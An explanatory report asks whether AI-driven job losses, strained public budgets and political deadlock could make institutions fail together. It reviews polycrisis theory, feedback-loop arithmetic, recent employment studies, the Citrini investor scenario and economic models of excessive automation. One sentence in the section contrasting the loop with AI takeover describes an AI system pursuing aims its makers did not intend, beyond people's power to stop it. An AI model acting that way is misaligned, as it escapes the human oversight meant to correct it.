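# Could AI job losses, strained public budgets and political fragmentation bring institutions down together?

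## What synchronised institutional failure means

Synchronised institutional failure is the breakdown of several public or financial institutions in the same period, because one shock hits them all or because each failure brings on the next. In the scenario involving artificial intelligence (AI), AI takes over work that people were paid to do. Those people spend less and pay less tax, so governments have less money just when more households need help. Political parties fight over who should bear the loss, budgets come late or not at all, and policy gets worse, which leads to more job losses and starts the loop again. Citrini Research, a firm that writes for investors, published a fictional account of the economic half of this loop in 2026.

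Synchronised institutional failure is a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very harmful outcome. This report covers the period from now to the early 2030s. Displacement, or the loss of work, includes layoffs, lower wages and jobs that never open, so a country could see a good deal of it without a wave of layoffs.

### When an institution has failed

An institution has failed when it can no longer do its core job, such as passing a budget, paying benefits, honouring debts or keeping order. By this definition, a parliament that still passes its budget on time has not failed, even if voters despise it.

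Institutional failure comes in degrees. An institution under strain still does its job, but late, badly or at a higher cost. In a temporary failure, it stops doing that job but later resumes it in roughly the same form. In a lasting breakdown, it does not resume the job, or does so only on a much smaller scale.

| Institution | Strain | Temporary failure | Lasting breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Budgets pass months late | Funding lapses and offices close for weeks | No majority can pass a budget, year after year |
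| Benefits agency | Claims take ten weeks instead of three | Payments stop for a month | The state pays a fraction of what it promised |
| Treasury | Interest costs crowd out other spending | It misses a payment and makes it good within weeks | It defaults and cannot borrow for years |
| Banks | They lean on central-bank loans | They close until a rescue arrives | Depositors lose money and lending does not recover |

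The US has had several government shutdowns, which belong in the third column. One temporary failure is close to ordinary politics. The risk here is that several failures happen at once, or that one moves into the last column.

Those last two columns are hard to tell apart while events are still unfolding. Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Global polycrisis*, picture a system as a ball in a basin. Slow pressures make the basin shallower, a sudden event knocks the ball out, and the crisis lasts until the ball settles again. If it rolls back into a basin that is still shallow, another crisis can easily follow. It may instead settle somewhere new that is stable but has "widespread economic deprivation and political repression", so the harm can continue after the crisis ends. Mark, Holder and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Polycrisis*, doubt that societies have an equilibrium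 to leave, since they change all the time. A test based on function avoids that dispute, because one can check whether the payments resumed.

### Three ways for failures to coincide

Lawrence and colleagues borrow a sorting from ecologists who had compared thirty kinds of abrupt shift in ecosystems.

The simplest case is a common shock. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the sanctions that followed disrupted energy and food markets at the same time, and neither disruption had to cause the other. AI could cause a similar shock. If firms dismissed many well-paid office workers in one year, income-tax receipts would fall and missed mortgage payments would rise, hurting the treasury and the banks at the same time.

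In a chain, by contrast, the first failure causes the second. Drezner (2023), in *Are we headed toward a "polycrisis"?*, describes how the bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 spread through a link that few people had known existed. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund that savers considered almost as safe as cash, had put some of its assets into Lehman. With that money frozen, the fund had to price its shares below a dollar, and credit markets everywhere seized up.

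Mutual reinforcement occurs when a chain of effects worsens the problem that started it. In an example from Lawrence and colleagues, economic turmoil breeds grievances, grievances bring populist leaders to power, and those leaders cut the country off from the world economy, which deepens the turmoil. The leaders then blame foreigners or internal enemies and benefit from doing so. Lawrence and colleagues name Venezuela, Turkey and Sri Lanka among the countries where this has happened, but they don't estimate how strong any of the links was.

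The distinction matters in practice because a common shock does no new damage once it ends, while a chain can break at a single link. If the Reserve fund had owned no Lehman debt, it would have had no loss on it to pass on. Mutual reinforcement can continue after its original cause has ended, and it can leave governments with two crises, neither of which they can resolve first. Two institutions failing in the same year is not evidence for any one of the three over the others.

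### Stresses, triggers and spread

The phrase "synchronous failure" comes from the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon. *Synchronous failure* (Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues, 2015) builds it into a two-stage framework.

In the first stage, pressures build slowly inside separate systems. Each system seems to change little until the pressure on it exceeds its capacity to cope, and then its behaviour changes abruptly. Homer-Dixon and colleagues call the threshold "overload" and the pattern "long fuse big bang". In the second stage, triggers push several systems into crisis at nearly the same time, because earlier links between the systems have already synchronised them. The crises merge and spread outward through the networks that connect them.

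Some pressures cause a system to fail only in combination, as an outbreak needs both a pathogen and the insect that carries it, while others can do so alone. If a budget collapse requires all three of fast displacement, heavy public debt and a deadlocked legislature, a country that lacks one of them is fairly safe. If any one is enough, far more countries are exposed. Homer-Dixon and colleagues leave this to be settled case by case, which is reasonable, but it means their framework alone cannot be used to estimate how probable a failure is.

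Homer-Dixon and colleagues use 2008 as their main example. Crude oil rose from $90 a barrel in January to nearly $150 in June, then fell below $50 by the end of the year. They link oil prices to the banking crisis, which most people remember as a separate event. In their account, cheap credit had fed growth, which raised demand for oil, while builders had put up vast housing tracts in California, Nevada, Arizona and Florida that made sense only if petrol stayed cheap. When petrol passed $4 a gallon in early June, more of the owners defaulted, and securities built on their mortgages lost value. Homer-Dixon and colleagues offer this as one possible trigger of the crisis and acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on any. Subprime lenders had been failing since early 2007, so expensive petrol can at most have worsened a crisis that had already begun.

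The episode ended when central banks injected trillions of dollars and governments nationalised failing banks. They could do this because the state had not failed along with private finance. In the AI loop, the state's own ability to act is also in doubt.

That loop fits the framework's account of how crises unfold better than its account of what causes them. Homer-Dixon and colleagues trace future crises to three long trends: an economy that presses against natural limits, ever denser connections, and growing sameness in technology and institutions. They expect such crises to be more "biophysical" in origin than those of the past, but AI could cause job losses without any shortage of oil or grain. The third trend may well apply, since many firms that buy the same few AI models could cut the same kinds of job in the same year.

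The timing of AI job losses also makes them hard to classify as a stress or a trigger. Lawrence and colleagues measure stresses in years and decades, and triggers in days and months. Public debt and partisan division are stresses, and a failed sale of government bonds would be a trigger. If AI displaced many workers over two or three years, the losses would fall somewhere between the two. They would be too slow to look like an emergency, but possibly too fast for schools, pension rules and tax codes to adapt.

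### Polycrisis and its critics

"Polycrisis" is a more fashionable word for much the same idea. The French theorists Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined it in the 1990s, and the World Economic Forum's meeting at Davos in January 2023 made it famous. Lawrence and colleagues tried to make it more precise, defining it as crises in several global systems that become causally entangled, so that their joint harm differs from, and usually exceeds, the harm they would have done separately. They distinguish a polycrisis from a catastrophe, because although it could in the extreme kill a tenth of humanity or more, it could also be a long decline in how well people live. They list AI among the systems in upheaval and call its effects on employment unclear but probably unprecedented.

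Many readers were unimpressed. At Davos the historian Niall Ferguson called the idea "just history happening". The economist Noah Smith made a more useful objection in 2022 on his blog, Noahpinion. He argued that people see connections that are weak or absent, and that diagrams full of arrows make this more likely. In his view, loosely linked crises behave like a mixed portfolio of investments, in which one improves while another gets worse. He also argued that the world has many buffers: higher prices curb demand, central banks raise rates against inflation, and voters punish leaders who go too far. China's slump in 2022 held down oil prices while Russia's war was pushing them up, an effect Smith calls a "polysolution".

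Drezner adds that if the systems are as complex and unpredictable as the theory holds, we can't assume that a crisis in one will make the others worse. His counterexample is the mild European winter of 2022–23, probably connected with climate change, which reduced the impact of Russia's gas cut-off. In *The mirage of polycrisis*, Cant (2025) argues that the concept offers a mass of empirical detail instead of a structural explanation. For AI and jobs, a structural explanation might start from who owns the machines and who collects the money that used to be paid as wages.

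*Dynamics of the polycrisis* (Delannoy, Verzier and colleagues, 2025) compiles six kinds of shock, including currency crises, floods and armed conflict, for 175 countries between 1970 and 2019, and examines which kinds struck the same country in the same year. After 2000, these coincidences levelled off or declined in every region. The data don't include the size of each shock and stop just before the pandemic, so they cannot show whether large failures now happen together more often. The finding is still evidence against the assumption that synchrony rises automatically as the world becomes more connected.

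Mark and colleagues defend the word "polycrisis" by comparing it with older terms from disaster research. They call Japan's earthquake, tsunami and reactor meltdowns of March 2011 a "cascading disaster", and rate the chance of recovery from such events as high. In a polycrisis, by their account, continuing feedback between risk and harm leaves almost no time to recover before the next shock. Researchers can look for that pattern in real events, but because the definition of a polycrisis already includes poor recovery, poor recovery cannot also count as a finding about polycrises.

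The critics' objections to the label are fair, but they don't settle whether institutions could fail together. Smith and Lawrence describe similar mechanisms and disagree about whether those mechanisms dampen a crisis or worsen it. Political backlash is the clearest example. Smith counts it as a buffer, while in the AI loop it makes matters worse. Either could happen, because people who lose their jobs may elect a government that funds support for them or a legislature that cannot agree on a budget.

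### Loop gain

Much of this disagreement is about a single number, loop gain, which is how much change comes back after one trip round a feedback loop for each unit of initial change. The returning change is in the same direction as the initial change in a reinforcing loop and in the opposite direction in a balancing loop.

Suppose that AI removes a million jobs for good, and that the loss of spending, tax revenue and sound policy then costs another half a million. The gain is 0.5. The second loss causes a third of 250,000, and so on. With a gain of *g*, the total in millions is

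1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *g*), as long as *g* is below 1.

A gain of 0.5 therefore doubles the original loss, to two million jobs, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit. In practice, the losses grow until something outside the sum stops them, such as a rescue or a shortage of jobs left to lose.

Balancing loops subtract from the total gain. If reinforcing links have a gain of 0.9 and automatic stabilisers, the taxes and benefits that cushion a downturn without any new law, subtract 0.4, the net gain is 0.5 and the final loss is two million. If a government short of money then lets those stabilisers lapse, the same shock leads to a final loss of ten million, even though nothing about AI has changed.

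Budgets run on a yearly cycle and elections on a longer one, so the loop may complete only about five rounds by the early 2030s. After five rounds, a gain of 0.9 has produced a total loss of about 4.7 million jobs, rather than the eventual ten million, and a gain of 1.1 has produced about 7.7 million. Over so short a period, crossing the threshold at 1 makes a less abrupt difference than it does in the long run.

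The formula also explains why a risk of this kind has a long tail. Climate scientists met the problem first. Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, asked why estimates of global warming stretch so far upward, and, as RealClimate (2007) summarised their answer, the cause is that the response varies with 1/(1 − *f*), where *f* is the strength of the feedbacks. Put a best guess of 0.65 into the jobs example and the total is 2.9 million. If the true figure is lower by 0.25, the total drops to 1.7 million. If it is higher by the same amount, it is ten million. Modest uncertainty about the links becomes large and lopsided uncertainty about the outcome. (The terms need care: Roe and Baker note in their supplement that much of the climate literature swaps the meanings of "gain" and "feedback factor".)

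In practice, loop gain does not stay fixed, because buffers that work in a mild slump may run out in a deep one. Loop gain also differs from overload, although both have a threshold at 1. A big enough shock can overwhelm an agency even when the gain is low.

### How this differs from AI takeover and from a recession

The loop described here can occur even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks and every firm has lawful and sensible reasons to employ fewer people, because the damage comes from the sum of those decisions. This differs from an AI takeover, in which a system pursues aims that its makers did not intend and people can no longer stop it. Research that makes AI more obedient does not remove the risk of the loop, and might increase it slightly, because a dependable system can replace more workers than an erratic one.

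The difference from a recession is less sharp, and the loop might well begin with one. In an ordinary recession, spending or credit dries up, output falls, and firms lay off people they would gladly hire back. The shock is temporary, and with a gain below 1 its effects die away. The government is under strain but still works. Displacement by AI is a lasting shock unless the workers find new paid work, and the government's ability to respond is itself part of the loop. Cheaper borrowing helps a firm that lacks customers, but it does much less for a person whose job a machine now does for less money. Unemployment figures might look the same in both cases for the first few months, so output would be a better guide. In a recession, output falls along with wages, while under displacement, output and profits could rise as income-tax receipts fall.

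## How large the labour shock is so far, and how fast it could grow

US job totals so far show no sign of a recession or mass displacement. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026), and the government revised its figures for August and September up by a combined 84,000. If AI is displacing workers, it is doing so only in particular groups, or too slowly to affect the national total.

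### The gap among young workers

The best-known evidence of harm to a particular group comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time US employees each month at firms that used the payroll company ADP from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks, then tracked employment by age from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

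Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (an index of 89 instead of 110). This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

The 19 percent is a gap between two groups, one of which grew, rather than a rate of job loss. Total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only about 2 percent. Workers that young make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57 percent of them held exposed jobs in 2022, so even if AI caused the entire gap, it would amount to at most about 1.2 percent of all jobs in the sample. That is probably too high, because some people who would have become programmers will have taken less exposed jobs, raising employment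 in the comparison group. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent overall.

Whether AI caused the gap is less clear, but some evidence suggests it did. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly as an aid. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

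In their main regression, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the fall to 9 points. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The market for graduates may have weakened for some other reason, or AI may be reducing graduates' employment because language models are good at the codified knowledge that colleges teach. The regression can't distinguish between these explanations. In a summary of the revised study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists add that the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and that some of it predates generative AI.

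### Studies that find little or no effect

Danish data allow a more direct test because they show which workers and employers actually use AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 exposed occupations such as accounting, software development and customer support. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared adopters with similar non-adopters before and after chatbots arrived. They estimated average effects on earnings and hours close to zero, and could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent.

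Employment has fallen among young Danes in exposed occupations, much as it has in the United States. But the decline is no steeper at workplaces that encourage chatbot use than at those that don't. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the American gap, although the data end in December 2024, two years ago.

More recent American data point the same way. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey to examine June, July and August 2026, when recent graduates' unemployment is usually high. Their unemployment rate did not spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who want a job but aren't counted as unemployed makes the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader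 rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either. The ADP gap and this result can both be right, because a graduate who fails to get a job in software and takes one in a hospital lowers employment in an occupation exposed to AI without being unemployed.

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, studies the whole labour market. Its earlier work, described in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, found that the mix of occupations stayed broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. The lab's update of 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). However, a measure of the occupational mix would miss some kinds of harm, because the mix could stay the same even if every occupation hired fewer beginners.

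Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of a job's exposure to AI. A later study by the agency found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, as reported in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

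Two other findings are more worrying, though both need careful interpretation. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied, a shortfall of about 4.5 percent. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers accept that higher interest rates and the reversal of a pandemic hiring spree may explain part of the shortfall. The estimate also depends heavily on the trend line, and office work might not have kept growing at its pre-2020 pace anyway.

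*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo (Edlich and Slok, 2026), compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found no detectable effect on employment in the jobs where people use AI most, but a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023, with the largest declines among low earners. It estimated the lost income at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead found that employment adjusted while base pay changed little. The two studies use different data and measures of exposure, so neither refutes the other, but their disagreement is a reason not to rely heavily on either.

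### Why a null result need not mean no displacement

AI may not yet have saved enough time for the resulting job losses to be visible, so the null results don't quite support the conclusion that it has displaced hardly anyone.

The share of employment that AI could have removed so far is the product of three quantities: the share of working hours that went to tasks people now do with AI, the fraction of that time AI saves, and the fraction of the saved time that employers turn into lost employment instead of extra output. Suppose people use AI for tasks that used to take 6 percent of working hours, and finish them in two-thirds of the time. This saves 2 percent of all hours. Employment then falls by at most 2 percent, if employers convert all the saved time into lost employment, and doesn't fall at all if they use it only for extra output. A study with a margin of error of 2 percent cannot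 distinguish between these two extremes.

The Danish figures are close to this borderline. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained people to use them, 19 percent of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. An hour a day is about 13.5 percent of a 37-hour week, so this group alone saved roughly 2.6 percent of the hours worked there. Reported savings were smaller at other workplaces. If all the saved time had gone into shorter hours, the change might have been just visible at the workplaces that did most to promote chatbots and invisible at the rest. Humlum and Vestergaard also found that 85 percent of users said they put the saved time into other tasks at work. If those reports are right, little of it went into shorter hours in 2024.

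This argument works only while use is low. If AI cut a third of the time from tasks that fill 30 percent of working hours, converting all the saved time into job cuts would remove 10 percent of employment, which almost any study would detect. A null result at that point would be much stronger evidence that jobs are safe than a null result from 2024. The time saved must also be net of the hours people spend checking the AI's output. Full conversion also assumes that demand for the work stays fixed. When a service gets cheaper, customers may buy more of it, which gives a firm reason to keep its staff.

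Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can also miss job losses, because a firm that uses AI may win customers from one that doesn't, and the job losses then fall on the firm without AI. The firm using AI would look healthy even if total employment had dropped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also warn that firms that adopt AI already differ from other firms, and that firms may change their hiring in anticipation of AI. These problems weaken a finding of no effect, but they are not evidence that AI has displaced workers. The French Treasury seems about right to conclude, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026), that studies cannot yet determine the total effect, because too little time has passed and firms' adoption is still modest.

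### Why hiring freezes show up late

Where researchers find an effect, it comes mostly through hiring. In the ADP records, young workers in exposed occupations have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs since 2022. The gap opened because firms hired fewer of them. The Bank of Canada found a similar pattern behind the higher unemployment risk of exposed Canadian workers since 2019. People looking for exposed jobs had more trouble finding them, while rates of leaving or losing a job stayed about equal across occupations.

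A fall in hiring reduces employment gradually. For example, an occupation might have 1,000 workers, a tenth of whom leave each year, and employers who normally replace them all. If those employers cut hiring from 100 people a year to 50, employment falls to 950 after one year, 905 after two and about 865 after three, a drop of 14 percent without any layoffs.

Such a decline also doesn't show up in the usual warning indicators. Layoffs lead to unemployment insurance claims within weeks, but a graduate who has never worked usually can't claim. She may stay at university, accept worse-paid work or stop looking, and she doesn't count as unemployed in any of these cases. The treasury loses income tax too, but the loss is visible only when someone compares receipts with an old forecast.

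An employer that only stops hiring can't shrink faster than its staff leave, which gives schools and governments some time to adjust. Layoffs can shrink it much faster, and a recession could push firms from hiring freezes to layoffs quite suddenly if managers decided to stop keeping more people than they need.

### Why the past pace may mislead

Most of the employment evidence is about older AI systems than the ones firms are now buying. The Danish data end in 2024. The ADP records run to June 2026, but even they reflect decisions managers made based on what AI could do some months earlier.

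AI capabilities have improved quickly over the same period. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a software engineering benchmark on which AI scores rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024. They also cite tests in which AI matched or beat industry professionals nearly half the time on a set of economically valuable tasks. The economist Jason Furman chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, when it had roughly 35 staff. By November 2026, he judged that about ten people with AI could handle much of its analytical work. EconoTimes also reports that a system Furman built produced a 65-page economics paper about six hours after he gave it a short prompt, though he thought the paper was too weak for a mid-level journal.

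AI adoption has also spread. Genre and Parpais, writing for the Banque de France, report on a survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. Over the next three years, the firms expect larger productivity gains and a moderately negative effect on employment. The share of working hours that involve AI is well below two-thirds, so use could grow a lot even if no more firms adopt it.

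Job losses may not rise in proportion to AI's improvement. If a system does nine-tenths of a job, the employer still needs a person for the rest, and that person may use the time saved to produce more. Once the system can do the last tenth, the employer can cut the position. Losses could therefore stay small for years while AI improves and then rise quickly. If so, extending the 2023–26 trend in a straight line would underestimate later losses.

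That is only a possibility, and there is some evidence against it. Fairlie and Wu suggest that 2026 may be the first year in which enough people use AI at work for its effect on graduates to be detectable, and they still found none. Furman thinks meetings, testimony and persuasion are much less exposed to AI than analysis and writing. Casey Mulligan, a former economist at the same council, said that AI tools he built in two federal offices helped increase demand for economists.

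### From measurements to assumed shocks

Forecasts differ far more than measurements do. Humlum and Vestergaard compare two predictions from 2025. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, which would make a large labour shock from productivity gains unlikely. Amodei knows more about what AI laboratories are developing, but he also has a commercial interest in people believing that it is powerful. The low end of his unemployment range is about the peak US rate after the 2008 crisis, and no effect of AI measured so far is close to that.

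The scenarios in the table are the worked examples above, and they assume that every hour saved becomes lost employment. They have no dates because they depend on how much people use AI.

| Kind | Size of the shock | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Exposed US jobs at ages 22–25 are 19 percent below the pace of less exposed ones; cause uncertain | November 2022 to June 2026 | Brynjolfsson and colleagues |
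| Measurement against a trend | 1.5 million fewer US white-collar jobs than expected; cause uncertain | 2005–19 trend extended to 2026 | Irwin and Brown |
| Scenario | 2 percent fewer workers | When AI cuts a third of the time from tasks filling 6 percent of hours | Worked example |
| Scenario | 10 percent fewer workers | When those tasks fill 30 percent of hours | Worked example |
| Forecast | "Moderately negative" effect on employment at French firms | Three years from early 2026 | Firms surveyed by the Banque de France, in Genre and Parpais |
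| Forecast | Unemployment of 10–20 percent | One to five years from 2025 | Amodei, cited by Humlum and Vestergaard |

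## How lost wages could become lost spending and bad debts

Job losses on the scale that economists have measured so far would barely reduce a country's total spending, but much larger losses might reduce it noticeably. Workers are also customers and borrowers, so when firms cut their wage bills, firms could lose sales and banks could be left with loans that people can't repay.

The best-known version of this argument is CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), a fictional memo to investors published in February and dated June 2028. CitriniResearch called it a scenario rather than a prediction. Share prices dipped the week it was published, and the essay may have been part of the reason, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026).

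### The Citrini scenario

The chain starts with software. AI writes programs well enough that large companies force their software suppliers to cut prices by threatening to build their own. The suppliers lay off staff to protect their profits. Their customers are laying off staff too. Many suppliers charge per user, so a customer that lays off 15 percent of its workers also cancels 15 percent of its licences.

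Firms then spend part of what they save on more AI, which allows further job cuts. In one of CitriniResearch's examples, a company cuts its annual spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million, so its total costs fall by $15 million. Firms put off buying new equipment in an ordinary slump, but in this scenario weak sales lead them to buy more AI because it saves them money.

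The displaced workers find worse jobs. A product manager who earned $180,000 makes $45,000 driving for Uber, and people like her push down pay for existing drivers. Because high earners do so much of the spending, CitriniResearch reckons that a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment would cut discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent. Savings hide the damage for two or three quarters, but the United States is in recession by the second quarter of 2027.

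The trouble then spreads to private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks. These funds have lent heavily to software companies that private equity firms bought with borrowed money, on the assumption that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. In the scenario, the customer-service software company Zendesk breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan, and its lenders mark the loan down to 58 cents on the dollar. Investors in these funds can't withdraw their money at will, so there should be no run. But the fund managers also own life insurers and have put policyholders' savings into the same loans. When regulators demand more capital against those loans, the insurers have to raise money or sell assets in a falling market.

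Mortgages are the last to be affected, when borrowers with excellent credit start to miss payments because they have lost the salaries they borrowed against. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2 percent, the S&P 500 is 38 percent below its peak, and house prices in San Francisco have fallen 11 percent in a year.

CitriniResearch's scenario includes some brakes on this loop, although it describes the loop as one "with no natural brake". The interest rate on ten-year government bonds drops from 4.3 to 3.2 percent, which makes borrowing cheaper. The housing figures are also less alarming than they look, because someone who put down 20 percent and then lost 11 percent of the purchase price can still sell the house for more than she owes. She loses much of her deposit, but her bank probably gets its money back. Forced sales might push prices down further, though prices would have to fall considerably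 more before lenders lost much.

A bigger difficulty is CitriniResearch's idea of "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. Somebody buys whatever firms sell, and the money becomes somebody's income. If it no longer goes to workers, it goes to shareholders, AI companies and their suppliers. Whether total spending falls depends on what they do with the money.

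### Why firms might automate too much

Each firm might still find it profitable to keep cutting jobs even if every firm could see the slump coming. Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University showed how this could happen in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), using a model small enough to work through by hand.

Suppose *N* identical firms each have the same number of tasks. A person costs *w* per task and AI costs *c*, so automating a task saves *s* = *w* − *c*. The worker recovers a share *η* of the lost pay, through a new job or through benefits. Workers spend a share *λ* of their income on these firms' products. Each automated task therefore removes

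*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*

of demand. The firms split the market equally, so the firm that automates the task loses only *ℓ*/*N* in sales, and its rivals lose the rest.

Some tasks are harder to automate than others. For a firm that has already automated a share *α* of its tasks, the next one costs an extra *kα*, where *k* measures the difficulty. The firm stops when that extra cost equals its own net saving, *s* − *ℓ*/*N*, which gives

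*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) / *k*.

If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of demand and choose

*α* = (*s* − *ℓ*) / *k*.

With a single firm, the two answers are the same. The gap between them grows as the number of competitors rises, because each firm then bears a smaller share of the damage it causes.

In an example with *w* = 1, *c* = 0.3, *λ* = 0.5, *k* = 1 and a very large number of firms, the gain in profit per task compared with no automation is (*s* − *ℓ*)*α* − *kα*²/2.

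| | Workers recover 30 percent of lost pay | Workers recover 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Demand lost per automated task | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Tasks automated by competing firms | 70 percent | 70 percent |
| Tasks automated at the joint optimum | 35 percent | 60 percent |
| Firms' gain under competition | 0 | 0.175 |
| Firms' gain at the joint optimum | 0.061 | 0.180 |

When workers recover only 30 percent of their lost pay, competing firms automate twice as much as would be best for them as a group, and their profits end up the same as before AI. Their gain in profit is exactly zero only because of these particular numbers. With many firms, the gain is zero whenever *ℓ* is half of *s*, and if *ℓ* is larger, firms are worse off than if nobody had automated.

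When workers recover 80 percent of their lost wages, competing firms still get 97 percent of the largest possible gain, so there is hardly a trap. Firms automate 70 percent of tasks in both the good and bad cases, since each firm ignores almost all of the demand it destroys. Because reabsorption differs, workers' combined pay falls by 49 percent in the bad case and 14 percent in the good one. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs (*η* above 1), firms would automate too little.

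Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax of *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*) on each automated task, which charges a firm for the sales its rivals lose. Here the tax is about 35 percent of the wage if workers recover 30 percent of their pay, and 10 percent if they recover 80 percent. A tax on profits wouldn't discourage automation, because it takes the same fraction of profit however much a firm automates. A universal basic income would support demand but wouldn't change how much a firm saves by automating another task. A voluntary agreement between firms would fail too, because each would gain by breaking it.

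The tax works in theory, but a government would have to know which tasks AI had taken over and the value of *η*, which nobody can yet estimate well for AI. Firms might also move the work abroad. Falk and Tsoukalas don't intend the tax to be permanent. According to Suan Dusit University's *Paper Review* (2026), which covers their June revision, the tax loses its purpose once AI can do most work far more cheaply than people. Even a planner who cared about workers would then choose full automation, and a basic income funded from profits would have to replace wages as a source of demand.

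### What the model leaves out

The baseline model makes the trap look worse by assuming that owners spend none of their profits on the firms' products, nobody invests, and there is no central bank.

Falk and Tsoukalas extend their model to include owners' spending, which reduces automation only slightly. With seven firms, the share of tasks they automate falls from 65 to 61 percent if owners spend half their profits on the firms' products. The share that would be best for the firms jointly stays at 35 percent.

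Investment might do more to replace the lost spending. In the model, the money firms pay for AI disappears from the market, but real AI companies use it to hire engineers and build data centres, and the people who do that work buy things.

The missing central bank is the most serious of the three. If it cut interest rates until total spending recovered, other people's purchases would make up for each lost wage. Then *ℓ* would in effect be zero, and 70 percent automation would be the right amount for firms as a group, though the displaced workers would still be poorer. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, reach a similar result in a fuller model. They find that AI can cause a slump, because workers spend more of their income than owners do, and that expansionary monetary policy can turn the slump into a boom. This is difficult because AI also worsens the short-run trade-off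 between inflation and employment. Bayraktar, in *The Demand Externality of Automation*, adds saving and share ownership, and weighs productivity gains against the income that workers lose.

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models a city or region, which has no central bank of its own. Its law offices, design studios and other service firms all use AI already and must decide whether to keep their human teams. A team is a fixed cost, but it improves the service, so the firm keeps more of each dollar of sales after paying for AI. A firm should therefore keep its team only if its sales are high enough for the extra earnings to cover that fixed cost.

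For example, suppose a team costs a firm 10. The firm keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales with the team and 70 cents without it, so the team pays for itself if sales exceed 50. Suppose also that local wages support sales of 54 per firm if every firm keeps its team, but only 46 if every firm drops it. Either situation can last, because a firm does best to keep its team when all the others keep theirs, and would earn less by rebuilding its own when all the others have dropped theirs. But each firm earns 38.6 in the first situation and only 32.2 in the second.

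This changes the policy advice. In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, firms always gain by automating more, so only a continuing tax can restrain them. In Banerjee and Wang's, a temporary payment from automated firms to firms with teams would be enough, because once most teams are back they support one another. Expectations also matter, because firms starting with the same workforce will automate if they expect local demand to shrink, which makes it shrink, and rebuild their teams if they expect it to grow. An essay that frightened enough managers could in principle do some harm by lowering their expectations. Neither model is based on data from actual firms, and which one fits better depends on whether managers drop their teams mainly when business is slow.

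### From lost income to missed payments

Xupeng Chen tried to turn the whole Citrini chain into equations in a stress test published in March 2026. The stress test is one of the few attempts to put numbers on the link between AI and bad debts, but it is best read as a superseded draft. Its entry on the preprint server arXiv now holds a different paper, *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026), which is about the limits of the employment evidence.

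Chen describes three regimes. In the mildest, new tasks absorb workers about as fast as AI displaces them. In the next, AI displaces workers faster than new tasks absorb them, but the process is self-limiting. In the last, which he calls explosive, falling demand squeezes profits, firms respond by automating more, and the loop gain is above 1.

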